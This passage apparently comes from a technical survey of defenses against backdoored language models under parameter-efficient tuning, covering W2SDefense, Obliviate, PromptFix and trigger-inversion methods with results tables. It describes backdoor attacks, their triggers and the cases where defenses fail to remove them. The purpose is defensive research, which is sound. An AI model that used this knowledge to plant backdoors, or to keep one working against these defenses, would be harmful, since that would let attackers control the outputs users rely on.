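With W2SDefense, clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points in the worst case, and on models without a backdoor it did not fall on average. The method also worked when the attacker had poisoned the backbone with SST-2 itself, and when GPT-2 replaced BERT as the teacher. It was weakest against SynAttack on AG News, where plain LoRA left the backdoor almost intact and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded against W2SDefense on two of the three models.

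On LLaMA3 with BadNet, W2SDefense reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.11% when the add-on was P-tuning, but only to 20.35% when it was prompt tuning. Zhao and colleagues also tested two tasks other than classification on Qwen2.5. The ASR fell from 95.62% to 0.19% when the model summarised Chinese radiology reports, and from 90.14% to 3.10% when it solved mathematical word problems.

Feature alignment accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. With the InSent attack on SST-2, adding only the distillation term to the ordinary loss left the ASR at 84.27% on LLaMA3 and 91.20% on Vicuna. Adding only the alignment term lowered it to 5.39% and 5.83%, slightly better than the full method. On Qwen2.5, however, the ASR was 32.56% with alignment alone and 10.89% with the full method.

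The teacher never sees a triggered input either, so it is not obvious why alignment should help. Zhao and colleagues argue from information theory that alignment increases the information the student's hidden vectors carry about the label, but they give no derivation. Luong and Chen's threshold suggests another possible explanation. A label specifies only which side of a boundary the output should fall on, and the poisoned model's output may already be on the right side. Matching a target vector with thousands of entries from an unrelated model requires a thorough change in the representation, even when the predicted label is already correct. That should produce a larger update that encodes more of the clean task, though neither paper measures this.

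Luong and Chen object that a clean teacher is often impractical to obtain. This matters less for tasks such as English sentiment or news classification, where an official copy of BERT is easy to find. W2SDefense also requires much less than defenses that need a clean copy of the large model itself. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defense, which trains a clean model on a small part of the data and merges it with the backdoored one. It suits a user who outsourced the tuning and still has the original model, but not one whose only copy was already poisoned when they downloaded it from a hub.

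The objection has more force for demanding tasks. A teacher must be able to do the user's task reasonably well, and for their generation experiment Zhao and colleagues used a smaller model of the same architecture as the student. If a stranger has published an altered model for an unusual language or a specialised field, there may be no trustworthy smaller related model. For easy tasks, the problem is instead that a user with a good clean teacher might simply deploy the teacher. The large model may still be more accurate. W2SDefense reached about 96% on SST-2, while a clean, fully tuned BERT scored 91.97% in the tests reported in *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

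The user also cannot assume that a teacher model is free of backdoors. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that most earlier backdoors do not pass from teacher to student during distillation. They then built one that does, by making its trigger from several words that each occur separately in text commonly used for distillation.

Wu and colleagues raise a different objection, that W2SDefense needs too much clean data. They tested it on BERT models poisoned by six attacks, with a student about the same size as the teacher. The average ASR fell from 95.95% to 27.25% on SST-2 and from 99.19% to 3.34% on AG News. For SST-2 they trained on 100,000 IMDB reviews instead of SST-2 data, which may partly explain the weaker result. Their own method needs only 320 clean examples per label and lowered the average ASR further, to 1.79% on SST-2 and 0.81% on AG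 News. However, it also needs a few poisoned examples, which it finds by searching the poisoned training set. Someone who has downloaded only the finished model does not have that set.

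## Enlarging the add-on's weights and flattening attention

*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the add-on during training, whereas RoRA enlarges a LoRA update afterwards. Obliviate needs only the user's own labelled data, not the clean teacher that W2SDefense depends on. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. One rewards large weights in the add-on, and the other discourages the model from concentrating its attention on a few words. The method mainly targets task-agnostic backdoors and works with adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning.

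### Small add-ons and conspicuous triggers

Kim and colleagues first compared PEFT with full fine-tuning on a RoBERTa backbone poisoned with POR. They gave each tuned model the sentence "I love the cf movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. Full fine-tuning had moved the output vector far from the attacker's predefined vector, and the model chose the right label. PEFT had barely moved the output vector, partly because an add-on starts with weights at or near zero to keep early training stable. On SST-2, the norm of the add-on's weights stayed far below the backbone's throughout training.

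When a Transformer computes an output vector, it gives each input token an attention score that determines how much the token contributes. In backbones poisoned with POR, NeuBA, BadPre or UOR, the trigger received unusually high scores when the model computed the summary token's output. The pattern varied between layers and texts, so no single layer or cut-off identifies a trigger reliably.

Kim and colleagues tried using an existing detector to delete the words that contribute most to the prediction. This lowered the ASR, but clean accuracy fell sharply because it also deleted many harmless words, such as "love" in a film review, that should strongly affect the prediction. Kim and colleagues therefore left the input unchanged and trained the model to depend less on any one word.

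### The two losses

The amplification loss is the negative of the total size of the add-on's matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{amp}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{p \in P_i} \lVert W_p \rVert_2 .$$

Here $i$ runs over the layers of the Transformer, $P_i$ is the set of add-on matrices in layer $i$, and $\lVert W_p\rVert_2$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign makes the matrices grow. The reasoning is similar to that for the spectral threshold behind RoRA, but the L2 norm, unlike the spectral norm, counts growth in every direction.

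Which matrices grow depends on the add-on:

- In an adapter, they are the matrix that compresses each vector and the matrix that expands it again.
- In LoRA, they are $A$ and $B$. Kim and colleagues attached LoRA updates only to the query and value matrices of the attention step, which influence where each position looks and what information it picks up.
- In prefix tuning, they belong to a small network that produces the prefix vectors during training. The user keeps the vectors and discards the network.

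The attention loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{h \in H_i} \lVert a_h \rVert_2 ,$$

where $H_i$ is the set of attention heads in layer $i$. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side, and $a_h$ lists the scores it gives the input tokens when it computes the summary token's output.

A head's scores add up to 1, so the norm is smallest when every token gets the same score. For example, the norm is about 0.45 when five tokens get 0.2 each, but about 0.81 when a trigger gets 0.8 and the other four tokens get 0.05 each. Reducing the loss therefore spreads attention more evenly.

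The training texts contain no triggers, so flattening attention can work only if the effect carries over to triggered text. It appears to carry over, since the attention loss narrowed the gap between the trigger's attention scores and those of ordinary words in models poisoned with POR and tuned on SST-2.

The complete objective adds both terms to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{amp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{amp}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} .$$

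The task loss maintains accuracy on the user's data, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the strength of the other terms. After training, inference requires no second model or extra pass over each input.

### Choosing the loss weights and when to stop

A user without triggered inputs can't choose the loss weights by measuring the ASR, so Kim and colleagues use clean accuracy instead. They train with several values and keep the largest amplification weight $\lambda_{\text{amp}}$ and attention weight $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ that lower accuracy on validation data by at most 2 percentage points. They tried four values of each, from 0.001 to 0.005 for $\lambda_{\text{amp}}$ and from 0.01 to 0.05 for $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$. Trying every combination would take 16 training runs. The rule is slightly ambiguous, since one acceptable pair may have the larger amplification weight and another the larger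 attention weight.

Choosing the largest values makes sense because it is hard to tell from accuracy that a weight is too small. When Kim and colleagues varied $\lambda_{\text{amp}}$ on RoBERTa with adapters, the ASR of NeuBA and UOR changed widely while clean accuracy hardly moved. A user who picked a low value would see normal accuracy and might still have a working backdoor.

Stopping the weights from growing is harder, because the amplification loss has no minimum and keeps falling as they grow. The gradient of $-\lVert W\rVert_2$ is $-W/\lVert W\rVert_2$, which has length 1 however large $W$ is, so the push toward larger weights never weakens. The gradient of the task loss, however, shrinks as the model fits its training examples.

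Adding the other two losses does not guarantee a minimum either. If a column of LoRA's $B$ is zero, the matching row of $A$ can grow without limit while the product $BA$, and therefore everything the model computes, stays the same. The total loss keeps falling as the row grows. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the loss can fall without the defense getting stronger.

Early stopping, which ends training when the loss stops improving, is therefore of little use here. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that too much amplification can damage the model. They address it by fixing the training length in advance at each method's usual setting, which is 20 passes over the data for adapters and prefix tuning and 30 for LoRA. In their runs on SST-2, the backdoor had largely stopped working after 10 or 20 passes, depending on the add-on, and accuracy held up until the end. With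 a much larger or smaller dataset, the same number of passes would take a different number of training steps, so a user would have to work out again how much amplification is enough.

### Results against task-agnostic backdoors

In their main tests, Kim and colleagues poisoned the base versions of RoBERTa and BERT with six rare-word triggers, including "cf", "mn" and "tq". They then trained each add-on on 6,000 clean examples from SST-2, AG News or HSOL, a dataset of hate speech and offensive language. They measured the ASR with the same any-trigger count as Wei and colleagues.

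On RoBERTa, across three attacks, three add-ons and three datasets, Obliviate lowered the mean ASR by 83.6 percentage points, from 87.4% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy by 0.78 points. *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), the published conference version, reports the same reduction in ASR. On BERT, the mean ASR fell by 72.6 points, to about 8%, and accuracy fell by 1.67 points.

SST-2 was the hardest dataset. The table gives the ASR there in percent, before and after the defense.

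| Attack and add-on | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| POR, adapter | 100 → 5.18 | 100 → 4.00 |
| POR, LoRA | 100 → 9.04 | 100 → 55.83 |
| POR, prefix tuning | 100 → 4.64 | 100 → 17.46 |
| NeuBA, adapter | 100 → 4.79 | 100 → 10.09 |
| NeuBA, LoRA | 100 → 8.99 | 100 → 29.49 |
| NeuBA, prefix tuning | 99.88 → 8.45 | 42.26 → 17.78 |

After the defense, the ASR of BadPre, the third attack, was between 2.75% and 5.09% on RoBERTa and between 5.78% and 13.84% on BERT. Its undefended ASR on SST-2 was only about 51%, which understates the attack's strength, because its best trigger changed the predicted label of every input that did not already have the label it produces. The share of inputs changed by any trigger stays near half because BadPre's triggers seem to favor the same label. On AG News and HSOL, none of the three attacks exceeded 5% on RoBERTa or 7.38% on BERT after the defense.

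LoRA was the weakest of the three add-ons even in these tests. Averaged over attacks and datasets, the ASR after the defense on RoBERTa was 5.0% with LoRA, 3.1% with adapters and 3.2% with prefix tuning. On BERT, the corresponding figures were 14.5%, 4.8% and 5.6%. The worst single result was 55.83%, for POR with LoRA on BERT, but the same combination ended at 3.82% on the large version of BERT and 3.99% on the large version of RoBERTa. Either the method works better on larger models or its success depends on details of the individual run.

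UOR, which learns its output vectors instead of using preset ones, was harder to defend against. On RoBERTa, the defense kept UOR's ASR below 9% in every test. On BERT with prefix tuning and SST-2, it lowered the ASR only from 69.19% to 49.78%, and the most effective trigger still worked 91.65% of the time.

For BERT with adapters on HSOL, the ASR after the defense was 18.26%, but the maximum ASR was 82.41%, so the average hid a trigger that still worked. The ASR divides the any-trigger count by all the test texts, while the maximum considers only texts that do not already have the trigger's label. If that label is the most common one in the dataset, a trigger can flip most of the remaining texts to it and still produce a low overall rate. The backdoor would then still work for an attacker who wanted that label.

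Kim and colleagues also tested the defense on tasks other than classifying whole texts. On CoNLL 2003, where the task is to find names in text, the mean ASR after the defense was 1.21%. The defense worked less well on SQuAD, a standard dataset for answering questions about a passage. There they measured how far triggers lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For POR, the defense reduced this drop from 66.3 points to 7.3 with adapters, but only from 58.8 to 24.7 with LoRA and from 56.2 to 26.1 with prefix tuning.

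The same tests include ONION, an earlier defense that deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a separate language model, GPT-2. ONION removed many of the rare-word triggers, but the RoBERTa model still had an ASR of 52.22% for POR with LoRA on SST-2. It also lowered accuracy on HSOL by more than 12 points, perhaps because GPT-2 also assigns low probability to slang and misspellings. Two other earlier defenses, RAP and PSIM, reject suspicious inputs and mostly did worse than Obliviate on RoBERTa.

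### Clean backbones and purified ones

Kim and colleagues used SST-2 to measure how much the defense reduces accuracy when the backbone has no backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 0.16 to 1.31 points on RoBERTa and by 0.11 to 1.15 points on BERT, with prefix tuning losing the least on both. These losses are modest for routine use, but they did not repeat the test on the other datasets.

An alternative is to clean the backbone before freezing it. RECIPE, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, continues the backbone's pretraining under a regularisation penalty so that the model forgets the backdoor. This requires training all the weights, but only once, and a user can then train any number of add-ons on the purified backbone.

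Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on RoBERTa with POR and SST-2. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent.

| Defense | Adapter | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.26 / 100 | 93.30 / 100 | 92.26 / 100 |
| RECIPE | 90.72 / 32.38 | 89.68 / 25.05 | 89.79 / 12.72 |
| Obliviate | 91.10 / 5.18 | 91.16 / 9.04 | 91.21 / 4.64 |
| Both | 89.62 / 5.51 | 89.95 / 6.17 | 88.69 / 6.19 |

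Obliviate had a lower ASR and a higher accuracy than RECIPE with every add-on. The comparison puts RECIPE at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues limited its training to keep the loss of accuracy near 2 points, and longer purification might have removed more of the backdoor. They set that limit because a small add-on on frozen weights, unlike full fine-tuning, can do little to repair a backbone that purification has damaged. Using both methods helped only with LoRA, where it lowered the ASR by a further 2.9 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

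### What each loss contributes

Kim and colleagues ran the adapter version on RoBERTa with one loss at a time. These are the ASRs on SST-2 in percent.

| Attack | No defense | Attention loss only | Amplification loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 100 | 12.34 | 5.34 | 5.18 |
| NeuBA | 100 | 40.48 | 10.09 | 4.79 |
| BadPre | 51.22 | 4.98 | 13.38 | 2.75 |
| UOR | 53.59 | 22.53 | 13.25 | 6.38 |

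Amplification helps more than the attention loss against POR, NeuBA and UOR, which all corrupt the summary token's output directly. The attention loss helps more against BadPre, which damages the representation more generally. For POR, adding the attention loss to amplification gave almost no extra protection, and the model was 1.4 points more accurate without it. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used has good reason to keep both losses, since each alone left at least one attack with an ASR above 13%.

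The full method's limits are clearer against task-specific backdoors. It reduced the ASR from 100% to between 2.08% and 2.76% against word triggers on RoBERTa and SST-2. The ASR remained higher against triggers based on sentence structure, at 31.36% with adapters, 34.00% with LoRA and 42.98% with prefix tuning. Against triggers based on writing style, it was 14.69% to 22.37%.

This difference fits how the attention loss works. An inserted word takes attention away from its neighbours, creating a peak that the loss can flatten. A trigger based on sentence structure or style is spread over the whole text, so there may be no peak to flatten. With LoRA and a style trigger, the attention loss alone left an ASR of 99.12%, while amplification alone reduced it to 26.32%. Kim and colleagues conclude that amplification provides most of the protection against triggers of this kind. Their adapter results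 are a partial exception, since the attention loss alone reduced the structural attack's ASR to 34.65%, while amplification alone reduced it only to 52.52%.

Some of the remaining 31% to 43% may not come from the backdoor. A structural attack paraphrases the whole sentence, and a forced paraphrase can blur the opinion the classifier is supposed to recognise. Testing the same paraphrases on a clean model would show how much of the figure comes from the paraphrasing alone.

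### An independent retest

Li and colleagues also retested Obliviate for their survey of fine-tuning security. They used the poisoned RoBERTa models that Kim and colleagues had released, so the backdoors were the same. Without the defense, the ASR was at least 99.7% in all eight combinations they tried. The table shows their results with the defense beside the original ones.

| Attack, dataset and add-on | ASR, Kim and colleagues (%) | ASR, Li and colleagues (%) | Accuracy lost in the retest (points) |
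|---|---|---|---|
| POR, SST-2, adapter | 5.18 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| POR, SST-2, LoRA | 9.04 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| POR, AG News, adapter | 1.98 | 43.3 | 0.6 |
| POR, AG News, LoRA | 2.69 | 100 | 0.1 |
| NeuBA, SST-2, adapter | 4.79 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| NeuBA, SST-2, LoRA | 8.99 | 79.1 | 0.9 |
| NeuBA, AG News, adapter | 1.53 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| NeuBA, AG News, LoRA | 3.41 | 41.4 | 2.2 |

In the retest, the mean ASR was 16.8% with adapters and 57.7% with LoRA, compared with original averages of 3.4% and 6.0% for the same eight cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is much more dependable with adapters than with LoRA. They also found no support for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that it works better on tasks with more labels. ASR was lower on AG News than on SST-2 for NeuBA, but much higher for POR.

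Different ways of counting successes are unlikely to explain the gap between the two teams' results. In the original tests, the any-trigger, maximum and average rates were all low on RoBERTa in these eight cases, so none of them would give an ASR of 79% or 100%.

The loss weights are a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues chose them separately for each case, and Li and colleagues do not report their values. In the four LoRA runs of the retest, the ASR falls steadily as the drop in accuracy grows, from 100% with a drop of 0.1 points to 10.3% with a drop of 4.3 points. This is consistent with amplification being too weak in some runs and stronger than the 2-point rule allows in another. However, four runs are too few to establish the pattern, and the adapter runs don't follow it. In the original tests, the ASR for POR with LoRA on AG News also fell to 2.69% with almost no drop in accuracy.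 Differences in training length could have a similar effect, because the add-on keeps growing as long as training continues.

LoRA may also be harder to amplify because it trains fewer parameters. In these experiments, the number it trained was equal to 0.47% of RoBERTa's parameter count, compared with 1.44% for adapters. Kim and colleagues mention the small number of parameters as a limit on what amplification can do.

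Where the add-on sits in the model may also matter. An adapter adds its output directly to the vectors that pass from layer to layer. LoRA, as Kim and colleagues used it, changes only the query and value matrices, and the frozen feed-forward steps then process the result. If LoRA's updates start out as weak as *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* found, they may also have to grow more before they can counteract the backdoor.

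The loss could add to the difficulty because it rewards growth in $A$ and $B$ separately, while the model uses only their product. That product can stay small if the large parts of one matrix line up with the small parts of the other. The two matrices of an adapter have a similar weakness, so this alone would not give adapters an advantage. Neither team reports the size of $BA$. A user could compute it without triggered inputs and compare it with the frozen weights to see whether amplification had strengthened the update or only enlarged $A$ and $B$.

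## Learning a prompt that cancels the trigger

RoRA and Obliviate strengthen the add-on without knowledge of the trigger. A more direct approach is to search the poisoned model for an input that sets off the backdoor, then train the add-on against that input. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) does this with two sets of soft tokens, one that imitates the trigger and another that learns to neutralise it, while the model stays frozen. It builds on earlier methods that also search for triggers but then repair the model by retraining its weights.

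### Searching for a trigger in text

Researchers call the search trigger inversion. The defender takes a few clean texts, picks a label $y'$ that the attacker may have chosen, and looks for a short sequence of tokens $t$ that makes the model give every text that label:

$$\hat t = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x\oplus t),\,y')\big].$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the text $x$ with $t$ inserted. The defender repeats the search for each label. If the model has a task-specific backdoor, the attacker's label should be much easier to reach than the others.

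With images, gradient descent can carry out this search by changing the pixels a little at a time, but words can't be changed gradually. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and gradients cannot pass back through the lookup to choose a different token. Trying every sequence is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion sequences of length three.

A search can bypass the embedding table by optimising the embedding directly, but the result usually matches no word. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". The search produced an embedding that flipped the classifier's output on all 20 sample sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", flipped it on only a quarter of them.

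Words that naturally suggest the target label can also outrank the trigger's own words in a search for the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, poisoned a small sentiment model so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" produced the label "positive". They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The token "seriously" came 830th, far behind words such as "Effective" and "adept".

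The inversion methods PICCOLO and DBS replace the choice of a word with adjustable weights over a vocabulary, so that gradients can guide the search. PICCOLO spreads its weights over 7,000 whole words, so all the pieces of a word change together. This helps with a word like "immensity", which the tokenizer splits into "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method searched for the three pieces separately and returned "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO collects likely trigger words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the whole trigger. Liu and colleagues ran it on 240 DistilBERT classifiers, half of them backdoored, from TrojAI, a US government competition in detecting backdoored models. It classified 91.7% of them correctly.

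DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, searches over every token the model knows. At each trigger position it uses a weighted average of the token embeddings $e_j$, with weights

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)} .$$

The search adjusts the numbers $w_j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. When the temperature is high, the average blends many tokens, so the search is smooth but the result isn't a word. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token but makes it easy for the search to get stuck. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is small enough. If the loss stays too large, DBS raises the temperature again, adds random noise to the $w_j$ and continues.

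### Why a frozen backbone blocks the usual repair

PICCOLO stops once it has judged the model. DBS continues to a second stage, in which the defender uses the recovered trigger $\hat t$ to retrain the model. In its general form, this stage teaches the model to give the correct label both with and without the trigger:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x\oplus\hat t;\theta),\,y)\big].$$

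On 20 sentiment classifiers, Shen and colleagues reduced the average ASR from 98.0% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.2%.

The minimisation is over $\theta$, the weights that a PEFT user has frozen. Unfreezing these weights would give up the savings of PEFT, and with only a handful of labelled examples, a model can easily overfit when all its weights can change.

Zhang and colleagues add that the second stage depends on how well the first one worked. They compare three triggers with the tokens that DBS recovered (a hyphen marks a word fragment).

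| True trigger | Tokens recovered by DBS |
|---|---|
| intense felt constitutions immensity | -rani, grandmaster, ambassador, property, epic, properties, covert, powerful, renaissance, stress |
| frankly show remark certainly alliances aware | backstage, abroad, preserved, cockpit, descriptions, -ometer, antilles, -chrome, only, greta |
| tale | -ize, -ount, necklace, -ttes, -bm, spin, terminology, securities, manufactures, -gles |

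DBS found none of the true words, although "epic" and "powerful" are perhaps loosely related in meaning to "immensity". The tests in *CSO-LLM* gave similar results on a newer model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Across ten copies poisoned with mislabelled examples containing "Tell me seriously", DBS and PICCOLO each recovered one of the 30 trigger tokens.

The repair can work even if the recovered sequence is worded very differently from the trigger. DBS reduced the ASR to about 5% in its own tests, so a sequence that looks nothing like the trigger can apparently activate enough of the same backdoor. This also supports the approach in PromptFix, which doesn't try to recover real words.

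### Two sets of soft tokens

PromptFix places a fixing prompt $p$ and an imitation trigger $t$ in front of the text, and optimises them against each other:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,w_p\,\mathcal{L}(f(p\oplus x),\,y) \;-\; \min_t \mathcal{L}(f(p\oplus t\oplus x),\,y')\Big].$$

The inner minimisation searches for the trigger that best produces the attacker's label $y'$ despite the prompt. Because of the minus sign, the outer minimisation searches for the prompt that makes even this trigger fail. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text, and $w_p$ sets the weight of that term.

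With only a few examples, the first term is a weak safeguard, since a prompt could fit those examples and still spoil everything else. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second safeguard,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}} = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(p\oplus x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ is the backbone's output vector for the summary token. It penalises the prompt for changing how the model represents clean text. The poisoned model can serve as its own reference here because it behaves normally when no trigger is present. The term needs no labels either, so the user can also apply it to unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles.

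Each soft trigger token is a distribution over the vocabulary, as in DBS, and enters the model as an average of real token embeddings weighted by that distribution. This keeps the imitated trigger near embeddings that text can produce, which makes sense because an attacker has to type the real trigger. Unlike DBS, PromptFix never rounds the average to a single token, so one position can combine several candidate tokens. Each soft prompt token, by contrast, is a free embedding that training can move anywhere, because the user feeds the prompt into the model as vectors.

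### The algorithm

The practical version uses ten tokens of each kind and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the frozen model once on each clean example, and store its loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ and its output vector $\phi(x)$.
2. Hold the prompt fixed and adjust the trigger for 100 steps to lower $\mathcal{L}(f(p\oplus t\oplus x),\,y')$.
3. Hold the trigger fixed and adjust the prompt for 100 steps to lower

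$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f(p\oplus t\oplus x),\,y) - \mathcal{L}_0 + c,\;0\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}} .$$

4. Return to step 2, for 25 rounds in all.

Step 3 trains the prompt to restore the correct label $y$, whereas the formal objective only drives the model away from the attacker's label $y'$. Restoring $y$ is the better goal when there are more than two labels, because a model driven away from $y'$ could still predict another wrong label. The separate loss for clean labels is also absent, so only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}}$ protects clean accuracy.

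Zhang and colleagues set the loss threshold, $c$, to −0.1, so the first term switches off once the loss on triggered text is within 0.1 of the model's original loss on clean text. Without a threshold, training could keep lowering the loss on a few examples long after the model labeled them correctly. Pausing the term also gives the next trigger search a better chance of finding what remains of the backdoor.

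The paper appears to contain two errors that would affect an implementation. Its complete objective has a plus sign before the inner minimum, which would train the prompt to help the trigger. Its pseudocode also resets both $p$ and $t$ to zero in every round, which would discard the prompt's earlier training. The accompanying description of gradual removal makes sense only if the prompt carries over between rounds.

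The user doesn't know the target label $y'$, so they run the procedure for each possible label. They score each label by the mean of the imitation trigger's success rate on the training examples across rounds, minus the standard deviation. The label with the highest score is the suspected target. A repair takes less than an hour on one workstation graphics card, but the number of runs grows with the number of labels.

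### Results with very few examples

The main test used 100 poisoned DistilBERT classifiers from TrojAI that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Their triggers were characters, words or phrases, and some worked only in one part of the text. Zhang and colleagues repaired the classifiers with two or four clean examples (2-shot and 4-shot). They also tried repairing them with IMDB film reviews instead of Amazon reviews, and tested a RoBERTa model on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR for the attacker's label, both in percent.

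| Data for the repair | No repair | DBS | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2-shot | 88.4 / 91.1 | 64.1 / 12.3 | 75.9 / 15.9 |
| Amazon, 4-shot | 88.4 / 91.1 | 71.2 / 10.6 | 75.2 / 10.6 |
| IMDB, 2-shot | not given | 67.1 / 18.8 | 72.8 / 16.7 |
| IMDB, 4-shot | not given | 71.5 / 12.0 | 73.6 / 10.9 |
| IMDB, 8-shot | not given | 79.6 / 8.4 | 77.9 / 4.9 |
| BoolQ, 2-shot | 80.9 / 99.8 | 70.9 / 48.2 | 72.5 / 29.7 |

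On the TrojAI models, PromptFix's main advantage over DBS is accuracy, and that advantage shrinks as the number of examples increases. With eight IMDB examples, DBS was more accurate, probably because it has far more parameters to adapt to the new domain. DBS was also at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues removed its usual step of comparing the suspect model with a clean one, which the user would not have.

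An extended version of PromptFix, with the loss threshold and extra unlabelled text, had an ASR of 12.9% in the 2-shot setting and 10.0% in the 4-shot setting, with accuracies of 73.4% and 75.2%. The 2-shot ASR averages for the basic and extended versions look wrong. The basic version's 15.9% is lower than both figures it should combine, 18.1% for character triggers and 16.4% for words and phrases. Weighting the groups as in the other rows gives about 17% for the basic version and 12% for the extended one.

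Both methods lose a lot of accuracy in reaching a low ASR. PromptFix lowered the Amazon classifiers' accuracy by about 13 points, while Obliviate, with 6,000 training examples, lowered it by less than 2. The errors also seem to be uneven between the two labels. In a two-label task, any mistake on a text outside the attacker's class gives it the attacker's label. Yet in the 4-shot test only 10.6% of triggered texts received that label, while about 25% of clean texts got a wrong one. The prompt may therefore have made the model less likely to predict the attacker's label for any text, which would lower the ASR without removing much of the backdoor. Accuracy figures for each label would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

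The drawback was much smaller in a second set of tests, on BERT models poisoned for SST-2 by five attacks. LWP spreads the poison across the layers, EP changes only the trigger word's embedding, and TrojanLM hides its trigger words in fluent sentences written by a language model. SynBkd, like SynAttack, uses a sentence structure as its trigger. The fifth attack was NeuBA.

| Attack | No repair | DBS | PromptFix |
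|---|---|---|---|
| LWP | 91.3 / 99.8 | 78.2 / 45.2 | 90.2 / 21.6 |
| NeuBA | 92.0 / 60.8 | 81.9 / 27.1 | 91.4 / 10.3 |
| EP | 90.6 / 100 | 73.0 / 12.6 | 90.4 / 12.9 |
| TrojanLM | 91.0 / 87.7 | 87.7 / 53.1 | 85.6 / 34.9 |
| SynBkd | 90.5 / 90.8 | 81.3 / 62.5 | 89.1 / 55.9 |

Here PromptFix lost less than 2 points of accuracy against four of the attacks and usually had a much lower ASR than DBS. The paper doesn't state how many examples these repairs used, so it is hard to tell why they did so much less damage.

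In further 4-shot tests on ten TrojAI models with triggers of at least six tokens, the ASR was 70.0% with one imitation trigger token, 39.7% with five and 14.3% with ten. A user who allows too few tokens for the attacker's phrase may therefore leave much of the backdoor working. Lengthening the prompt from one token to two reduced the ASR from 56.2% to 20.9%, and ten tokens reduced it to 14.3%, but accuracy fell from 87.3% with one token to 75.3% with ten. In a separate test on ten models, 20 examples per class gave an ASR of 6.8% and an accuracy of 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the loss threshold or $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLS}}$ separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

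### Triggers that soft tokens cannot imitate

PromptFix can only defend against what its imitation trigger finds. SynBkd, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, still succeeded more than half the time. Word-based search can help detect such triggers, however. Liu and colleagues detected models poisoned by the same attack with at least 90% accuracy, because its rewritten sentences often began with phrases such as "when you". But detecting a phrase is easier than neutralising the whole structure. Triggers based on writing style may leave even fewer fixed words to find, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any.

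SOS, an attack that works only when several trigger words appear together, was even harder to remove. Its training data include correctly labeled texts with only some of the words, so an incomplete trigger has no effect. PromptFix left its ASR at 72.1%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the method removing a backdoor piece by piece. Taking a majority vote over five copies of each text, with ten tokens masked in each copy, reduced the ASR to 31.2%.

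They also argue that soft tokens can imitate triggers that work only in certain positions. Older Transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding, so a soft token could in principle represent the sum of the two. But an unconstrained embedding could do this more easily than PromptFix's averages of vocabulary embeddings, which may not be able to reach the required sum. The argument also doesn't directly apply to models such as LLaMA, which encode position inside the attention step.

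A more basic limit is that the method needs a target label, and a task-agnostic backdoor has none until the user has trained a classifier. Zhang and colleagues propose training the fixing prompt together with the user's task prompt, but they report no experiment that does this. Their NeuBA result is encouraging, but most of their evidence comes from poisoned classifiers that were already trained, not from clean add-ons trained on a poisoned backbone. Text generation may have no target label at all, and a loss on individual tokens may not capture the harmful behaviour.

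### Later work on search and repair

No independent retest of PromptFix seems to have appeared by late 2026. Newer papers have instead improved the search for real words or found other ways to carry out the repair. *CSO-LLM* penalizes candidate triggers that move the model's internal vectors in the same direction as genuine examples of the target label. In the "Tell me seriously" example, the penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to second. On the poisoned Qwen3 models, the method recovered all 30 trigger tokens, while DBS and PICCOLO each found one. The exact search takes about 1,400 minutes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 for DBS, and it still requires a fixed set of one-token answers.

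*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to write the candidate triggers, and its tests include triggers based on style and sentence structure. The method then retrains the victim model's weights to repair it, so a PEFT user would have to adapt the repair step.

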